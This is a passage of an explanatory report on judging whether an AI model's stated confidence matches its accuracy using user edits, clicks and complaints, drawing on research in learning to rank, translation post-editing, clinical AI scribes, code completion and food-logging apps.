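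### Trust bias and the affine click model

Inverse propensity weighting can tolerate some mistaken clicks if they are equally likely at every rank people look at. Trust bias makes them more likely near the top. Vardasbi and colleagues use a model with three probabilities for each rank. A searcher looks at the result with probability θ. Having looked, the searcher clicks with probability ε₊ if the result is relevant and ε₋ if it isn't. For a result with relevance r,

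P(click) = θ × [ε₊ × r + ε₋ × (1 − r)] = α × r + β

where α = θ × (ε₊ − ε₋) and β = θ × ε₋. This is an affine function of relevance, meaning a straight line that doesn't have to pass through zero. Each rank has its own slope α and its own constant β.

In the next table, searchers who look at a relevant result always click it. They also click 40% of the irrelevant results they see at rank 1, 10% of those at rank 2 and none at rank 3.

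| Rank | θ | α | β | True relevance | Click rate | Click rate ÷ θ | (Click rate − β) ÷ α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 30% | 58% | 58% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 40% | 23% | 46% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Dividing by the propensity now puts the least relevant result first, but subtracting the constant before dividing by the slope recovers the true relevance. Different weights wouldn't have been enough, because a completely irrelevant result would get clicks from 40% of searchers at rank 1 and from none at rank 3, and no positive weights can make those two rates equal.

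The correction-rate equation has the same form, with stated confidence in place of rank:

| Search results | Food diary |
|---|---|
| Rank | Stated confidence |
| Click rate | Correction rate |
| Relevance | Error rate |
| θ × ε₊, the chance of a click on a relevant result | Detection rate |
| β, the chance of a click on an irrelevant result | False correction rate |
| α, the difference between those two chances | Detection rate minus false correction rate |

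The last column of the numerical table therefore applies the Rogan-Gladen formula under a different name. But trust raises β in search, because searchers who trust the ranking click on more irrelevant results at the top, while in the diary it lowers the detection rate, because users who trust "90%" leave more wrong entries uncorrected.

False corrections can also make a simple weighting give the wrong error rates. When users change 5% of right entries in the diary with meaningless confidence, the correction rates are 21.5% at low confidence and 9.5% at high confidence. Dividing these by the detection rates of 60% and 20% gives error rates of 36% and 48%, which makes the high-confidence entries look worse. Subtracting 5% from both the correction rates and the detection rates before dividing gives the true error rate of 30% at both levels.

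All of this requires the right values of α and β. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2021), in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, describe the usual methods as circular because they need good estimates of relevance to find α and β, and vice versa. They also show that errors in these values bias the result even with unlimited data. If an analyst thought that searchers clicked 30% of the irrelevant results at rank 1 instead of 40%, the first result's estimated relevance would be 40%, tying it with the second.

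To avoid this circularity, they sort results at the same rank into two clusters by click rate and treat the cluster with high rates as relevant. This works because a search engine can show the same page for the same query thousands of times. A diary entry usually has one user, who either corrects it or doesn't, so there is no rate to sort by.

### Behaviour that no reweighting can undo

Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, proves that these methods can't be extended to every kind of behaviour. Nearly all of them assign one value to a click and another to the absence of a click, and then average the values. The values can depend on how the result was displayed. Inverse propensity weighting, for instance, assigns 1 ÷ p to a click and 0 to no click. If the values are v₁ and v₀, and the click rate is P, the average is

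P × v₁ + (1 − P) × v₀ = v₀ + P × (v₁ − v₀)

This is linear in P, so it can equal the relevance of every result only if the click rate is also linear in relevance. The slope and constant can't depend on a result's relevance, because the analyst would then have to know that relevance before choosing them.

Oosterhuis gives the example of people who look at the whole list and click one item, with a probability equal to its share of the list's total relevance. If the other items have a combined relevance of 0.01, an item with relevance 0.01 gets 50% of the clicks, one with 0.1 gets 91%, and one with 1 gets 99%. No method that averages fixed values can turn those click rates back into relevance.

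Something similar could happen in the diary if users fix only the worst mistake in each meal. They would correct every error in a meal with one wrong ingredient, but only a quarter of the errors in a meal with four. The detection rate would then depend on the number of errors, which is what the auditor is trying to measure. Having experts check random entries would avoid this problem.

Oosterhuis notes that supposedly unbiased methods are rarely unbiased in practice, even when the behaviour has the right form. Real behaviour doesn't match the model perfectly, the propensities are only estimates, and most researchers clip them.

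### Tests on Baidu's search logs

Many successful tests of these corrections used simulated clicks, which researchers often generated from the same model of behaviour that the correction assumed. Results from real logs have been less encouraging. The Chinese search engine Baidu released records of 1.2 billion searches, along with expert relevance grades for almost 400,000 query-document pairs. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) trained ranking models on the clicks and tested them against the experts' grades.

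The table shows their results for language models they trained from scratch. The ranking score adds up the experts' grades for the top ten results, with less weight for lower positions. "Pointwise" models learn from each result separately, and "listwise" models compare the results on a page.

| Training method | Ranking score (higher is better) | Click prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
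| Pointwise, no correction | 7.25 | 0.227 |
| Pointwise, relevance and position modelled together | 7.46 | 0.218 |
| Pointwise, inverse propensity weighting | 6.30 | 0.222 |
| Listwise, no correction | 8.48 | – |
| Listwise, inverse propensity weighting | 7.45 | – |
| Listwise, relevance and propensities learned in turn | 7.80 | – |

Both pointwise corrections made the model better at predicting clicks, but weighting made its rankings much worse. The weighted model scored 6.30, lower than the 6.69 that Hager and colleagues got by ordering the documents randomly. The best model used no correction. In a second set of experiments, with smaller models, corrections brought marginal gains at most, and the choice between pointwise and listwise training mattered far more.

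Four ways of estimating position bias found similar, strong effects, so a lack of position bias doesn't explain the result. Hager and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Searchers may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows. The experts also graded many documents from far down the list, which searchers would never have seen. Experts may also disagree with searchers about what is relevant, in which case better use of clicks wouldn't bring the ranking closer to the experts' grades.

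*RewardRank* (2025) did better on these logs with a different approach. It trains a model on whether a searcher clicked anything on the page, so that the model learns to judge whole lists. The model scored 8.42 on the experts' grades, compared with 8.23 for an uncorrected method and 7.88 for the better of two versions of inverse propensity weighting. The paper took both of those comparison scores from the 2024 study.

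Hager and colleagues (2025) give another reason why corrections for searchers' behaviour can fail on real logs. The quality of the ranking that produced the clicks doesn't matter if the model of that behaviour is perfect, but when the model is slightly wrong, a good ranking can make the resulting errors worse because more relevant results also appear higher. A food diary whose confidence ranks its entries well could have the same problem. Most of its errors would be at low confidence, where users also check more, so a slightly wrong model of checking could distort the estimated error rates.

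Position bias can also differ from person to person. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) addresses this but tests its method on simulated users, because Baidu's logs contain no information about individuals. The maker of a food diary has user accounts, so it could at least separate people who often correct entries from people who never do.

The gap between predicting clicks and judging relevance should worry an auditor most. Suppose a company models how carefully its users check entries, and its predictions of next month's corrections improve. The Baidu results show that its estimates of which entries are wrong could still get worse.

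### Good abandonment

Someone who searches for the time in Tokyo can read it at the top of the results page and leave without clicking. Search researchers call this good abandonment. A search engine that improves by showing more answers directly might therefore get fewer clicks.

In the Baidu data that Hager and colleagues analysed in 2024, 53% of searches had no click. Click records alone can't show how many of those searchers had found what they needed and how many had given up. Many studies leave these searches out because common training methods compare clicked results with unclicked ones. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025), for example, excluded searches with no click among the top ten results. Hager and colleagues kept them because a model can't learn how likely a click is if every search in its training data has one.

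Abandonment can also hide differences between confidence levels. Imagine an assistant that answers 1,000 questions with "90% sure" and 1,000 with "50% sure":

| Stated confidence | Left satisfied | Gave up | All who left without acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 700 | 50 | 750 |
| 50% | 350 | 400 | 750 |

The abandonment rate in the log would be the same for both, although eight times as many people gave up on the answers marked 50%. If the auditor counted everyone who left as satisfied, the model's stated confidence would seem meaningless.

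More detailed records, such as Baidu's logs of how long people spent on a page and whether they came back to the results, might help to separate the two groups, but these signals are ambiguous too. Joachims and colleagues cite one study in which reading time indicated interest in news stories, and another in which it didn't indicate relevance in search because it varied so much between people and tasks. A diary entry could stay open for a long time because the user was checking it carefully or because they were busy eating.

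### Why ad-click predictions are easier to check

In online advertising, the predicted chance of a click is a confidence figure that companies can check against their logs. Advertisers often pay per click, so an advertising system multiplies each bid by this chance to estimate what displaying the ad is worth. A $2 bid with a 1% chance is worth 2 cents per display, and a $1 bid with a 3% chance is worth 3 cents. If the true chance for the second ad is 1.5%, the system loses money by showing it instead of the first, so calibration matters as well as ranking.

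To check the predictions, the company counts clicks. If it showed ads a million times with a predicted 2% chance of a click, it should get about 20,000 clicks. If it gets 16,000, the predictions were 25% too high. Nobody has to decide whether the people who clicked were interested, because the system predicts all clicks, including accidental ones. The check covers only the ads the system chose to show, but for those ads the log contains the true outcome.

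Logged clicks are a fair test of click prediction but a poor test of relevance. *Isotonic Layer* (2026) describes a recommender with one component that uses position to predict clicks and another that ignores position to estimate relevance. On logged clicks, the first component improved the AUC (the same measure as AUROC) by 1.00% over the existing system, and the second by only 0.01%. The developers still used the relevance component in the live product, where a randomised test found significant improvements.

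A food diary could predict corrections and check those predictions, just as an advertiser does with clicks. In the diary with meaningless confidence, a program would be perfectly calibrated at predicting corrections if it gave low-confidence entries a 21.5% chance of being corrected and high-confidence entries a 9.5% chance. But corrections are only a proxy for errors. If the company subtracted those figures from 100% and displayed the result as confidence, the app would show "90.5% sure" on entries of which only 70% were right.

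## Edits and swaps recorded in deployed tools

No published study appears to have compared a language model's stated confidence with what users of a live product later edited, swapped or deleted. The closest research covers tools that log edits but show no confidence, tools that use some other confidence score, and experiments that imitate everyday work.

| Tool | Confidence score | What researchers compared it with |
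|---|---|---|
| Receipt reader | Stated confidence | An answer key |
| Land-record reader | Token probability | Transcriptions that staff had typed earlier |
| Translation | Token probability | Professional translators' edits |
| Speech transcription | The speech system's score for each word | Reference transcripts, and edits in an experiment |
| Code completion | Token probability, and a predicted chance of an edit | Programmers' edits in an experiment |
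| Clinical notes and replies | None | – |
| Meal logging | None | – |

The only row with stated confidence involves no users.

### Reading forms and records

That row comes from *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 5 to fill in 13,859 fields from 800 documents in CORD, a collection of receipts. Only 49% of the fields were right, but the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.845, far above the 0.53 to 0.65 that Kumaran found on multiple-choice questions. If users of such a tool corrected most errors, they would change low-confidence fields clearly more often than high-confidence ones.

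Other models' stated confidence may be much less informative. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small model, mostly on questions about short passages of text. Its stated confidence was close to chance at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, and took only eight different values across 10,705 answers. The average token probability of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.80.

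Alves and Vermeersch want to use such scores to decide which answers a person reviews. Answers above a threshold would skip review. A company that did this would get no corrections on the model's most confident answers, so it couldn't use its log to check whether they were right.

*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system now in government use in Bangladesh. A model reads scans of old land registers and drafts the digital record. A staff member checks every draft, and a second person approves it.

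The system's confidence in a field is the lowest probability of any token in it, because one wrong digit in a plot number attaches land to the wrong record. If a number has three tokens with probabilities of 0.999, 0.998 and 0.62, the field gets 0.62. This score had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, depending on the field. The first token's probability alone performed close to chance on the registers' index pages, since the misread digit often comes later.

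When every field scores at least 0.99 and no automatic warning appears, the page goes to a quick check. The reviewer sees the values beside the scan and either confirms them with one key or opens the full editor. In a test on index pages from villages that the model hadn't seen in training, 53% of pages met the confidence threshold, and 99.3% of those had no errors. About 27% of the other pages had at least one error.

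Reviewers presumably look harder at pages in the full editor, so the chance of catching an error varies with confidence by design. That difference could hardly reverse the ranking here. Even if quick checks caught every error, the two groups would have equal correction rates only if full reviews missed about 97% of errors, ignoring any correct pages that reviewers change. There would be no such margin if stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55.

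The exact error rate of the quick-checked pages is harder to get from corrections. Only 19 of the 2,702 confident pages were wrong, and a reviewer pressing one key might miss them all. Accuracy on these pages fell below 99% in five of the 15 test villages. Munim and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold and an audit of the quick-checked pages whenever the system moves to a new village.

Reviewers would change an estimated 2.3% of the characters on index pages and 4.1% in full records. These figures come from comparing the drafts with older manual transcriptions, not from logged edits. In a separate timing study, four operators worked about three times faster with drafts than by typing. On index pages, 59 of 60 checked drafts matched the older transcription in every field, compared with 56 of 60 pages typed by hand.

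An edit in this tool nearly always fixes an error, because the reviewer's job is to copy what the register says. Owners' names may be an exception, because staff check them against national identity records and could change a name that the model read correctly but a clerk misspelled decades ago. An unedited page is fairly good evidence that the model read it correctly if the reviewer compared it with the scan.

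### Translation and the cost of an edit

Professional translators often work by post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation instead of starting from nothing. The standard measure of how much they change is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate:

HTER = (words inserted, deleted or replaced + phrases moved) ÷ words in the corrected translation

HTER can be lower for a serious mistranslation than for a stylistic change. Suppose a lease says that the tenant must pay the deposit, and the machine writes "The tenant must not pay the deposit". The translator deletes "not", which is one edit in a corrected sentence of six words, so the HTER is 17%. If the machine had written "The tenant must pay the deposit" and the translator preferred "Renters have to pay the deposit", three replacements would give an HTER of 50%.

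Researchers used HTER to build quality estimation programs, which predict how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with. They trained the programs to predict how much editing a new sentence would need, using source sentences, machine translations and the HTER scores from translators' edits. Some programs also mark individual words as probably right or wrong. The programs learn translators' habits along with the machine's errors, so a high predicted score can reflect phrasing that translators dislike.

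*Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows how large a share of corrections can be matters of taste. Its dataset contains about 66,000 English sentences with machine translations into Sinhala and corrected versions. For most of the data, professional editors corrected Google Translate output, and stylistic changes were optional.

| Kind of text | Edits per 100 words |
|---|---|
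| Literature | 25.0 |
| Maths and health | 24.3 |
| Wikipedia | 14.9 |
| News | 7.9 |

GPT-5.2 classified 49.5% of a sample of 200 literary post-edits as purely stylistic. Three native speakers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with one another reasonably well. News edits mostly fixed spelling and punctuation. The edit rate for literature was three times that for news, but because about half of the literary edits were stylistic, this gap probably overstates how many more errors the literary translations had.

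Wijesiri and colleagues also trained models to imitate the editors. On literature, a small Gemma model moved the translations slightly further from the editors' versions, raising the edit rate from 25.0 to 25.9. The researchers then made it harder for the model to change the original translation, but relaxed this restriction where the model was confident about the next token. This gave an edit rate of 25.7, compared with 25.0 when they ignored confidence and mostly made the model copy the original. So token probability didn't identify the model's useful edits.

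They suspect the mixture of necessary and optional edits is to blame, and using quality estimation didn't solve the problem. They also note that in a 2023 competition on automatically correcting English-Marathi translations, no system improved on the uncorrected machine output.

A sentence that a translator left unchanged is better evidence that the model was right than an unchanged entry in a food diary, because the translator's job includes checking the sentence against the source. It still isn't proof, because an error such as a dropped "not" is easy to miss when the translation reads fluently, and a translator paid by the word has a reason to work quickly.

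### Speech transcripts with highlighted words

The closest thing to a test of whether confidence scores help people correct errors comes from research on speech recognition. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) first ran nine transcription systems on 90 three-minute English recordings. Each system gave every word a confidence score from 0 to 1. These scores come from the recognition software, not from a language model stating its confidence.

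Words with higher scores were more likely to be right in all nine systems, with AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.87. But most words in a good transcript are right, so even a fair ranking produces many false alarms. Kuhn and colleagues chose the best threshold for each transcript knowing which words were wrong. Even then, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags covered only 36% to 64% of the errors.

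Thirty-six native German speakers then corrected three German transcripts while listening to the recordings. About 6% of the words were wrong. Each participant worked once without highlighting, once with about 4% of words underlined, and once with a stricter threshold that underlined 13% to 21%. They had to keep up with the audio and couldn't replay it.

| Version | Average reduction in word error rate |
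|---|---|
| No highlighting | 47% |
| About 4% of words underlined | 48% |
| 13% to 21% of words underlined | 45% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and participants didn't rate the highlighted versions as significantly more efficient. Yet in the version with few underlines, the odds that participants modified an error were 2.64 times as high if the error was underlined. With many underlines, the difference was smaller and not significant.

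One explanation is that a few underlines shifted people's attention from some errors to others without increasing the total they fixed. Kuhn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which marking errors had this kind of effect. The underlined errors may also have been easier to notice even without underlining, since a word that the system scores as improbable often looks odd in the sentence. Comparing how often people fixed the same errors without underlining would help distinguish these explanations. An auditor who saw only the underlined version could mistake either effect for evidence about the scores.

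These participants only had to correct the transcript, and they still left about half of the errors. When people correct speech in real time, an unedited word is therefore weak evidence that the transcript was right. Edits usually fix real errors, because the recording shows what the speaker said, although some editors also tidy up grammar.

Words that the system leaves out are a separate problem because they have no score, so Kuhn and colleagues excluded 7,489 of them from the analysis. The food diary has the same problem if it gives a percentage for each item. It can show "90% sure" beside the rice and "70% sure" beside the chicken, but nothing for the oil it didn't list.

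### Code that programmers accept

In a 2023 experiment reported in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers Python code that OpenAI's Codex model had written and that always contained errors. Participants saw the code without highlights, with the least probable tokens highlighted, or with highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

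The last version needed a separate "edit model", which scored each token by the share of programmers who had changed it. Nine other programmers had corrected the same code, six for each task. If three of the six changed a minus sign, its score was 50%.

Participants finished faster and made more targeted changes when likely edits were highlighted, but highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over plain code. A token can be improbable because many alternatives are equally good, as with a function's name. In one case, the name had low probability, while the edit model predicted an edit to a "1" that should have been "-1".

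The comparison favoured the edit model because its scores came from people who had fixed the same code participants later saw. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a company could train a general version on its logs of programmers' edits. Such logs would miss errors that nobody noticed, whereas the nine programmers had unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) to help them find errors.

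Vasconcelos and colleagues also cite earlier work in which token probability predicted which suggestions programmers accepted. Token probability is therefore useful for deciding when to show a suggestion, but acceptance doesn't show that the code is correct. Programmers can accept code because it looks familiar, saves typing or gives them a draft to rewrite, and they can reject correct code because they had a different design in mind.

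Code review figures depend heavily on which event a company counts. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) reports that programmers at Google addressed 7.5% of all reviewers' comments by applying an edit that a machine-learning system had suggested. At Beko, an appliance maker, 73.8% of automated comments were "resolved". The two percentages measure different things, and neither is an accuracy rate. The paper distinguishes between applying a suggestion, closing a discussion and repairing the underlying problem.

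How long accepted code survives is a stricter measure than whether it was accepted. If a programmer accepts ten lines on Monday and deletes four on Tuesday, the acceptance log records a success, while a survival log records that six lines remain. But the programmer may have deleted the four lines because the customer cancelled a feature, and one of the remaining six may contain a bug in a case nobody has tried. Survival also depends on who rereads the code, and a busy file gets more scrutiny than a script that runs once a year.

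*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, distinguishes "expert nitpickers", who keep correcting the agent while pursuing a stable goal, from "mind changers", who alter the goal partway through. Nitpickers were the most common type. Even among "vibe coding" sessions, where people leave most of the programming to the agent, they made up 36.7%, while mind changers made up 4.6%. If other logs are similar, changes of mind account for a minority of the edits to code, though nitpickers may correct the agent to suit a preference as often as to fix a bug.

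### Clinical notes and replies to patients

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft a note that the doctor edits and signs. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians created 7,545 notes this way. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and found at least one problem in 32% of them. Omissions appeared in 18% of the rated drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

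The scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Every untouched note may have been fine, since about two-thirds of the rated drafts had no problem. But if untouched notes had problems as often as the others, about 5% of all notes entered patients' records with a problem nobody had tried to fix. Taylor and colleagues are still working to link the editing figures to the error ratings.

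The amount of editing doesn't seem to be a good substitute for those ratings. The ear, nose and throat doctors gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, but they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes with editing figures. Family doctors changed a median of 8%, although at least a quarter of the drafts they rated lost points. Treating edits as errors would therefore have ranked the two specialties in the opposite order from the ratings. However, the pilot included only three ear, nose and throat doctors, whose standards or house style may have been unusual.

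Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified by content 713 changes that 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, made to 200 AI-drafted notes. Some changes fell under several headings. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of the changes, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Only about 7% concerned language style.

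Clinicians' edits are more informative than the literary translators' edits, but many changes to clinical content added detail to a statement that was already true, such as changing "cramping" to "cramping at night". Clinicians also edit for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes doctors who rewrote drafts to meet billing rules, withstand legal scrutiny or follow the customs of their specialty.

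In 4% of the changes that Guo and colleagues classified, clinicians altered the certainty of a statement, for example from "due to" to "likely due to". These edits correct confidence that the draft expressed in words, so they could help an auditor find overconfident wording. The study doesn't show how often clinicians left such wording in place, because it sampled only notes that they had edited.

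AI is also commonly used to draft replies to patients, and the measured rate of use depends heavily on what counts as "using" a draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 replies sent during a Dutch trial. Clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases, but only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of the total, kept more than 10% of its text.

In one example, the draft told a patient to wait up to three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample. The clinician advised four weeks, expressed sympathy and explained what would happen if the result was high. A log would record this as one heavy edit, though it combines a change of medical advice, a friendlier tone and information the patient hadn't asked for.

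An unused draft is just as ambiguous. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system had written drafts for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. If a message didn't need a reply, ignoring the draft was not a judgement of its quality.

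Some researchers estimate edits in advance, much as translation researchers predict HTER. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) uses a model to compare a draft with a reply that a clinician wrote independently. If M pieces of content match, the clinician would have to delete D pieces and add A others, and the score is

edit-F1 = 2M ÷ (2M + D + A)

With six matches, two deletions and four additions, the score is 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. The score is based on the assumption that the clinician would want to reproduce the reference reply. In practice, a clinician may accept a different but adequate draft, or overlook content that should be deleted. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a similar comparison based on 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and concludes that editing AI drafts may take doctors longer than writing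 replies themselves.

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients so they could check whether the errors survived physicians' review. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately.

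If those ranges describe the separate drafts, the detection rate was only 25% to 35%. They also imply that at least a fifth of the physicians edited a faulty draft and left the error in. In a live log, those edits would count as corrections, even though the physician had changed something else. An auditor of long outputs should therefore check whether each edit addressed the error, rather than just count edited drafts.

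Human review works better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. According to the same paper, omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Omissions were also the most common problem in the Davis pilot, so signed notes may be least reliable for checking the errors the scribe makes most often.

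### Meal logs

There is less evidence on food diaries than on any of the other tools, although swapping an entry is one of the clearest corrections a user can make. Researchers have measured how inaccurate entries can be before users edit them. epocrates' *AI calorie-counting apps miss a third of meal calories* (2026) summarises a test at the US National Institutes of Health, where a research kitchen weighed each ingredient to a tenth of a gram. Four popular apps estimated the calories in 102 meals from photographs. The meals averaged 918 calories, and the apps' average errors ranged from about 250 to nearly 345 calories.

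All four apps underestimated fat by about 30 grams per meal. Since a gram of fat has about nine calories, that alone accounts for some 270 missing calories. Two of the apps had no significant error in carbohydrates. Users who hadn't cooked the meal could hardly notice the missing fat, so an untouched entry is very weak evidence about calories. (The results are preliminary, and the researchers took the photographs under standard conditions.)

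Bakar (2026), in *Enabling Personal Nutrition Tracking with AI-Supported Food Logging*, tested an app called SnappyMeal with six people, who logged more than 500 foods over three weeks. Participants liked being able to edit their entries, rating this 4.33 out of 5 on average. Three of the six said they had missed logging some meals because the process was too slow or cumbersome. People who find logging a chore are also likely to skip corrections, and an audit can't include meals they didn't log.

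SnappyMeal also asks users follow-up questions, such as what kind of meat is on the plate. Bakar tested the questions on 100 photographs with known nutritional content, with members of the research team answering them. The average calorie error was 149 without the questions and 162 with them, a difference well within the margin of error.

Some correct answers made the calorie estimate less accurate. When a team member confirmed that a plate held three strips of bacon, the calorie error rose from 101 to 173. Another answer, that some of the eggs were egg whites, cut the error in fat from 4.8 grams to 0.2 but raised the calorie error from 46 to 139.

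When a user correctly changes "whole eggs" to "egg whites" in a food-logging app, the app recalculates the calories and may get them wrong. The log would then show a corrected entry with less accurate numbers than the original. An auditor should therefore score the original food name, the original numbers and the recalculated numbers separately.

### Required reading and default acceptance

The same correction rate means different things in different tools. A translator is supposed to read every sentence, and a land-record reviewer every field, but an entry in a food diary stays unless somebody objects. If users change 3% of the entries in both a translation tool and a food diary, the translator has at least seen the other 97%, while the diary's unchanged entries include every meal that nobody looked at again.

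An acceptance rate can count entries that users never reviewed as accepted. *Send to which account?* (2025), which evaluates a system that drafts messages to scammers, defines the "human acceptance rate" as the number of unedited messages divided by the number of messages that operators reviewed. Applying this formula to a diary requires a count of reviewed entries, which most logs don't contain. If a company logged 1,000 entries and users changed 40, it might report 96% acceptance. If users had looked at only 200 entries, the rate among those would be 80%.

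A company can distinguish rejected suggestions from unanswered ones by asking users to record a decision on each. At GA technologies, a Japanese company, a tool called Kleene comments on programmers' code before a colleague sees it. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) explains that the programmer in a completed interactive session records a decision on every comment. This adds a step for each comment, which would be hard to justify for every entry in a food diary.

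Requiring users to make a decision doesn't guarantee that they make it carefully. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians had to send each reply themselves, yet most missed the planted errors. Easy access to the evidence may matter more than a required decision. The land-record tool shows the scan beside the draft, so users can check a digit at a glance, whereas checking a drafted reply may require opening the patient's chart and remembering the last appointment.

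Some products also change the model's later outputs in response to edits. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a tool that writes notes during a support case while the human agent corrects them. Each edit goes straight into the instructions for the next note. If a careful agent fixes the customer's account type in the first note, the later notes may need no correction. A careless agent could leave the same mistake in every note without recording an edit, and the model would then look more accurate in the careless agent's log than in the careful one's. An auditor could avoid this by comparing only the first note of each case.

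The company behind that tool also verifies the edits, because some reflect personal preference or the needs of one case. It stores each note before and after the change, then has a language model and a sample of human reviewers check whether the edited version is complete and correct. This removes bad corrections from the data, but it can't find errors that agents missed, since it leaves out notes that nobody edited.

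## Complaints, rephrasing and abandonment in chat and agent logs

A chatbot's answer usually has no fields to edit. Someone who gets a wrong answer can write another message, flag the answer or leave. A follow-up message is the most informative because it may explain what was wrong, but somebody has to work out whether it is a complaint.

### Sorting messages into complaints and praise

In 2024 Don-Yehiya and colleagues proposed a scheme with one category for praise and four for negative feedback. Liu and colleagues use the same scheme and add a label for messages without feedback, so every user message after the first gets one of six labels. Suppose a chatbot has replied that a bowl of pork fried rice contains 350 calories and that it is 90% sure. These invented follow-ups would fit the six labels:

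| Label | Possible follow-up |
|---|---|
| Positive feedback | "Great, thanks" |
| Rephrasing | "I meant a big restaurant portion" |
| Error pointed out without a correction | "That can't be right" |
| Error pointed out with a correction | "No, the packet says 620" |
| Request for missing information | "You left out the protein" |
| No feedback | "What goes well with salmon?" |

Only the third and fourth follow-ups dispute the 350 calories. The request for protein counts as negative feedback even if the calorie figure was correct. An auditor testing stated confidence should therefore count disputes separately from other negative feedback.

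Some messages fit two labels. One user wrote, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which is praise followed by a complaint that the answer was incomplete. Liu and colleagues found only five such messages among more than 400 and used a fixed priority order to choose one label for each.

They labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from the Chatbot Arena website, and 34 came from WildChat, whose creators offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for permission to share the conversations. (They later dropped one of the 75 because of a labelling mistake.) Two of the researchers both labelled about half of the conversations, and they measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

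kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for the choice among all six labels. If both people had marked 80% of messages as feedback, they would have agreed on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.70 would mean they agreed on about 90%. So people recognise feedback fairly consistently, but they agree less on what kind it is.

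There are too many conversations for people to read, often millions, so researchers use language models to label them. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations and worked examples. It found 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it marked as feedback were correct. With the instructions from the 2024 study, it found 27.0%. Most of the follow-ups in this test contained feedback, so a program that marked every message as feedback would have been right more often than GPT-4o-mini.

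An audit that relied on such a labeller would miss errors at one more stage. If users notice 40% of a chatbot's wrong answers, complain about half of those, and the labeller finds 36% of the complaints, the detection rate is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.07

If the labeller also saw complaints after 3% of right answers, the log would contain complaints after 7% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones. That difference would be too small for the Rogan-Gladen formula to give a reliable error rate.

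The stated confidence may also affect how the labeller classifies a reply. A model might label an ambiguous "Really?" differently after "I'm 90% sure" than after "I'm not certain". An auditor can prevent this by removing the stated confidence from the transcript before labelling and having people label a random sample at each confidence level.

### How often users give feedback

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found far less feedback in WildChat than Liu and colleagues did. They had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b classify the user's next message after each of 10,000 answers. About 82% of the messages were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

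| | Liu and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat material | 34 conversations | 10,000 follow-up messages |
| Who labelled it | The researchers | A language model, with 200 labels checked by hand |
| Follow-ups with feedback | 30 of 34 second messages, and 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward | 18% |
| What counted as feedback | Praise, complaints, rephrasing and requests for missing information | Explicit praise or criticism |

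The definitions explain part of the difference. Peng and colleagues checked 200 messages by hand and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The other 14% were relevant follow-up questions, some of which Liu and colleagues would probably have called requests for missing information. But even if all of these follow-ups counted as feedback, the total would rise only from 18% to about 30%.

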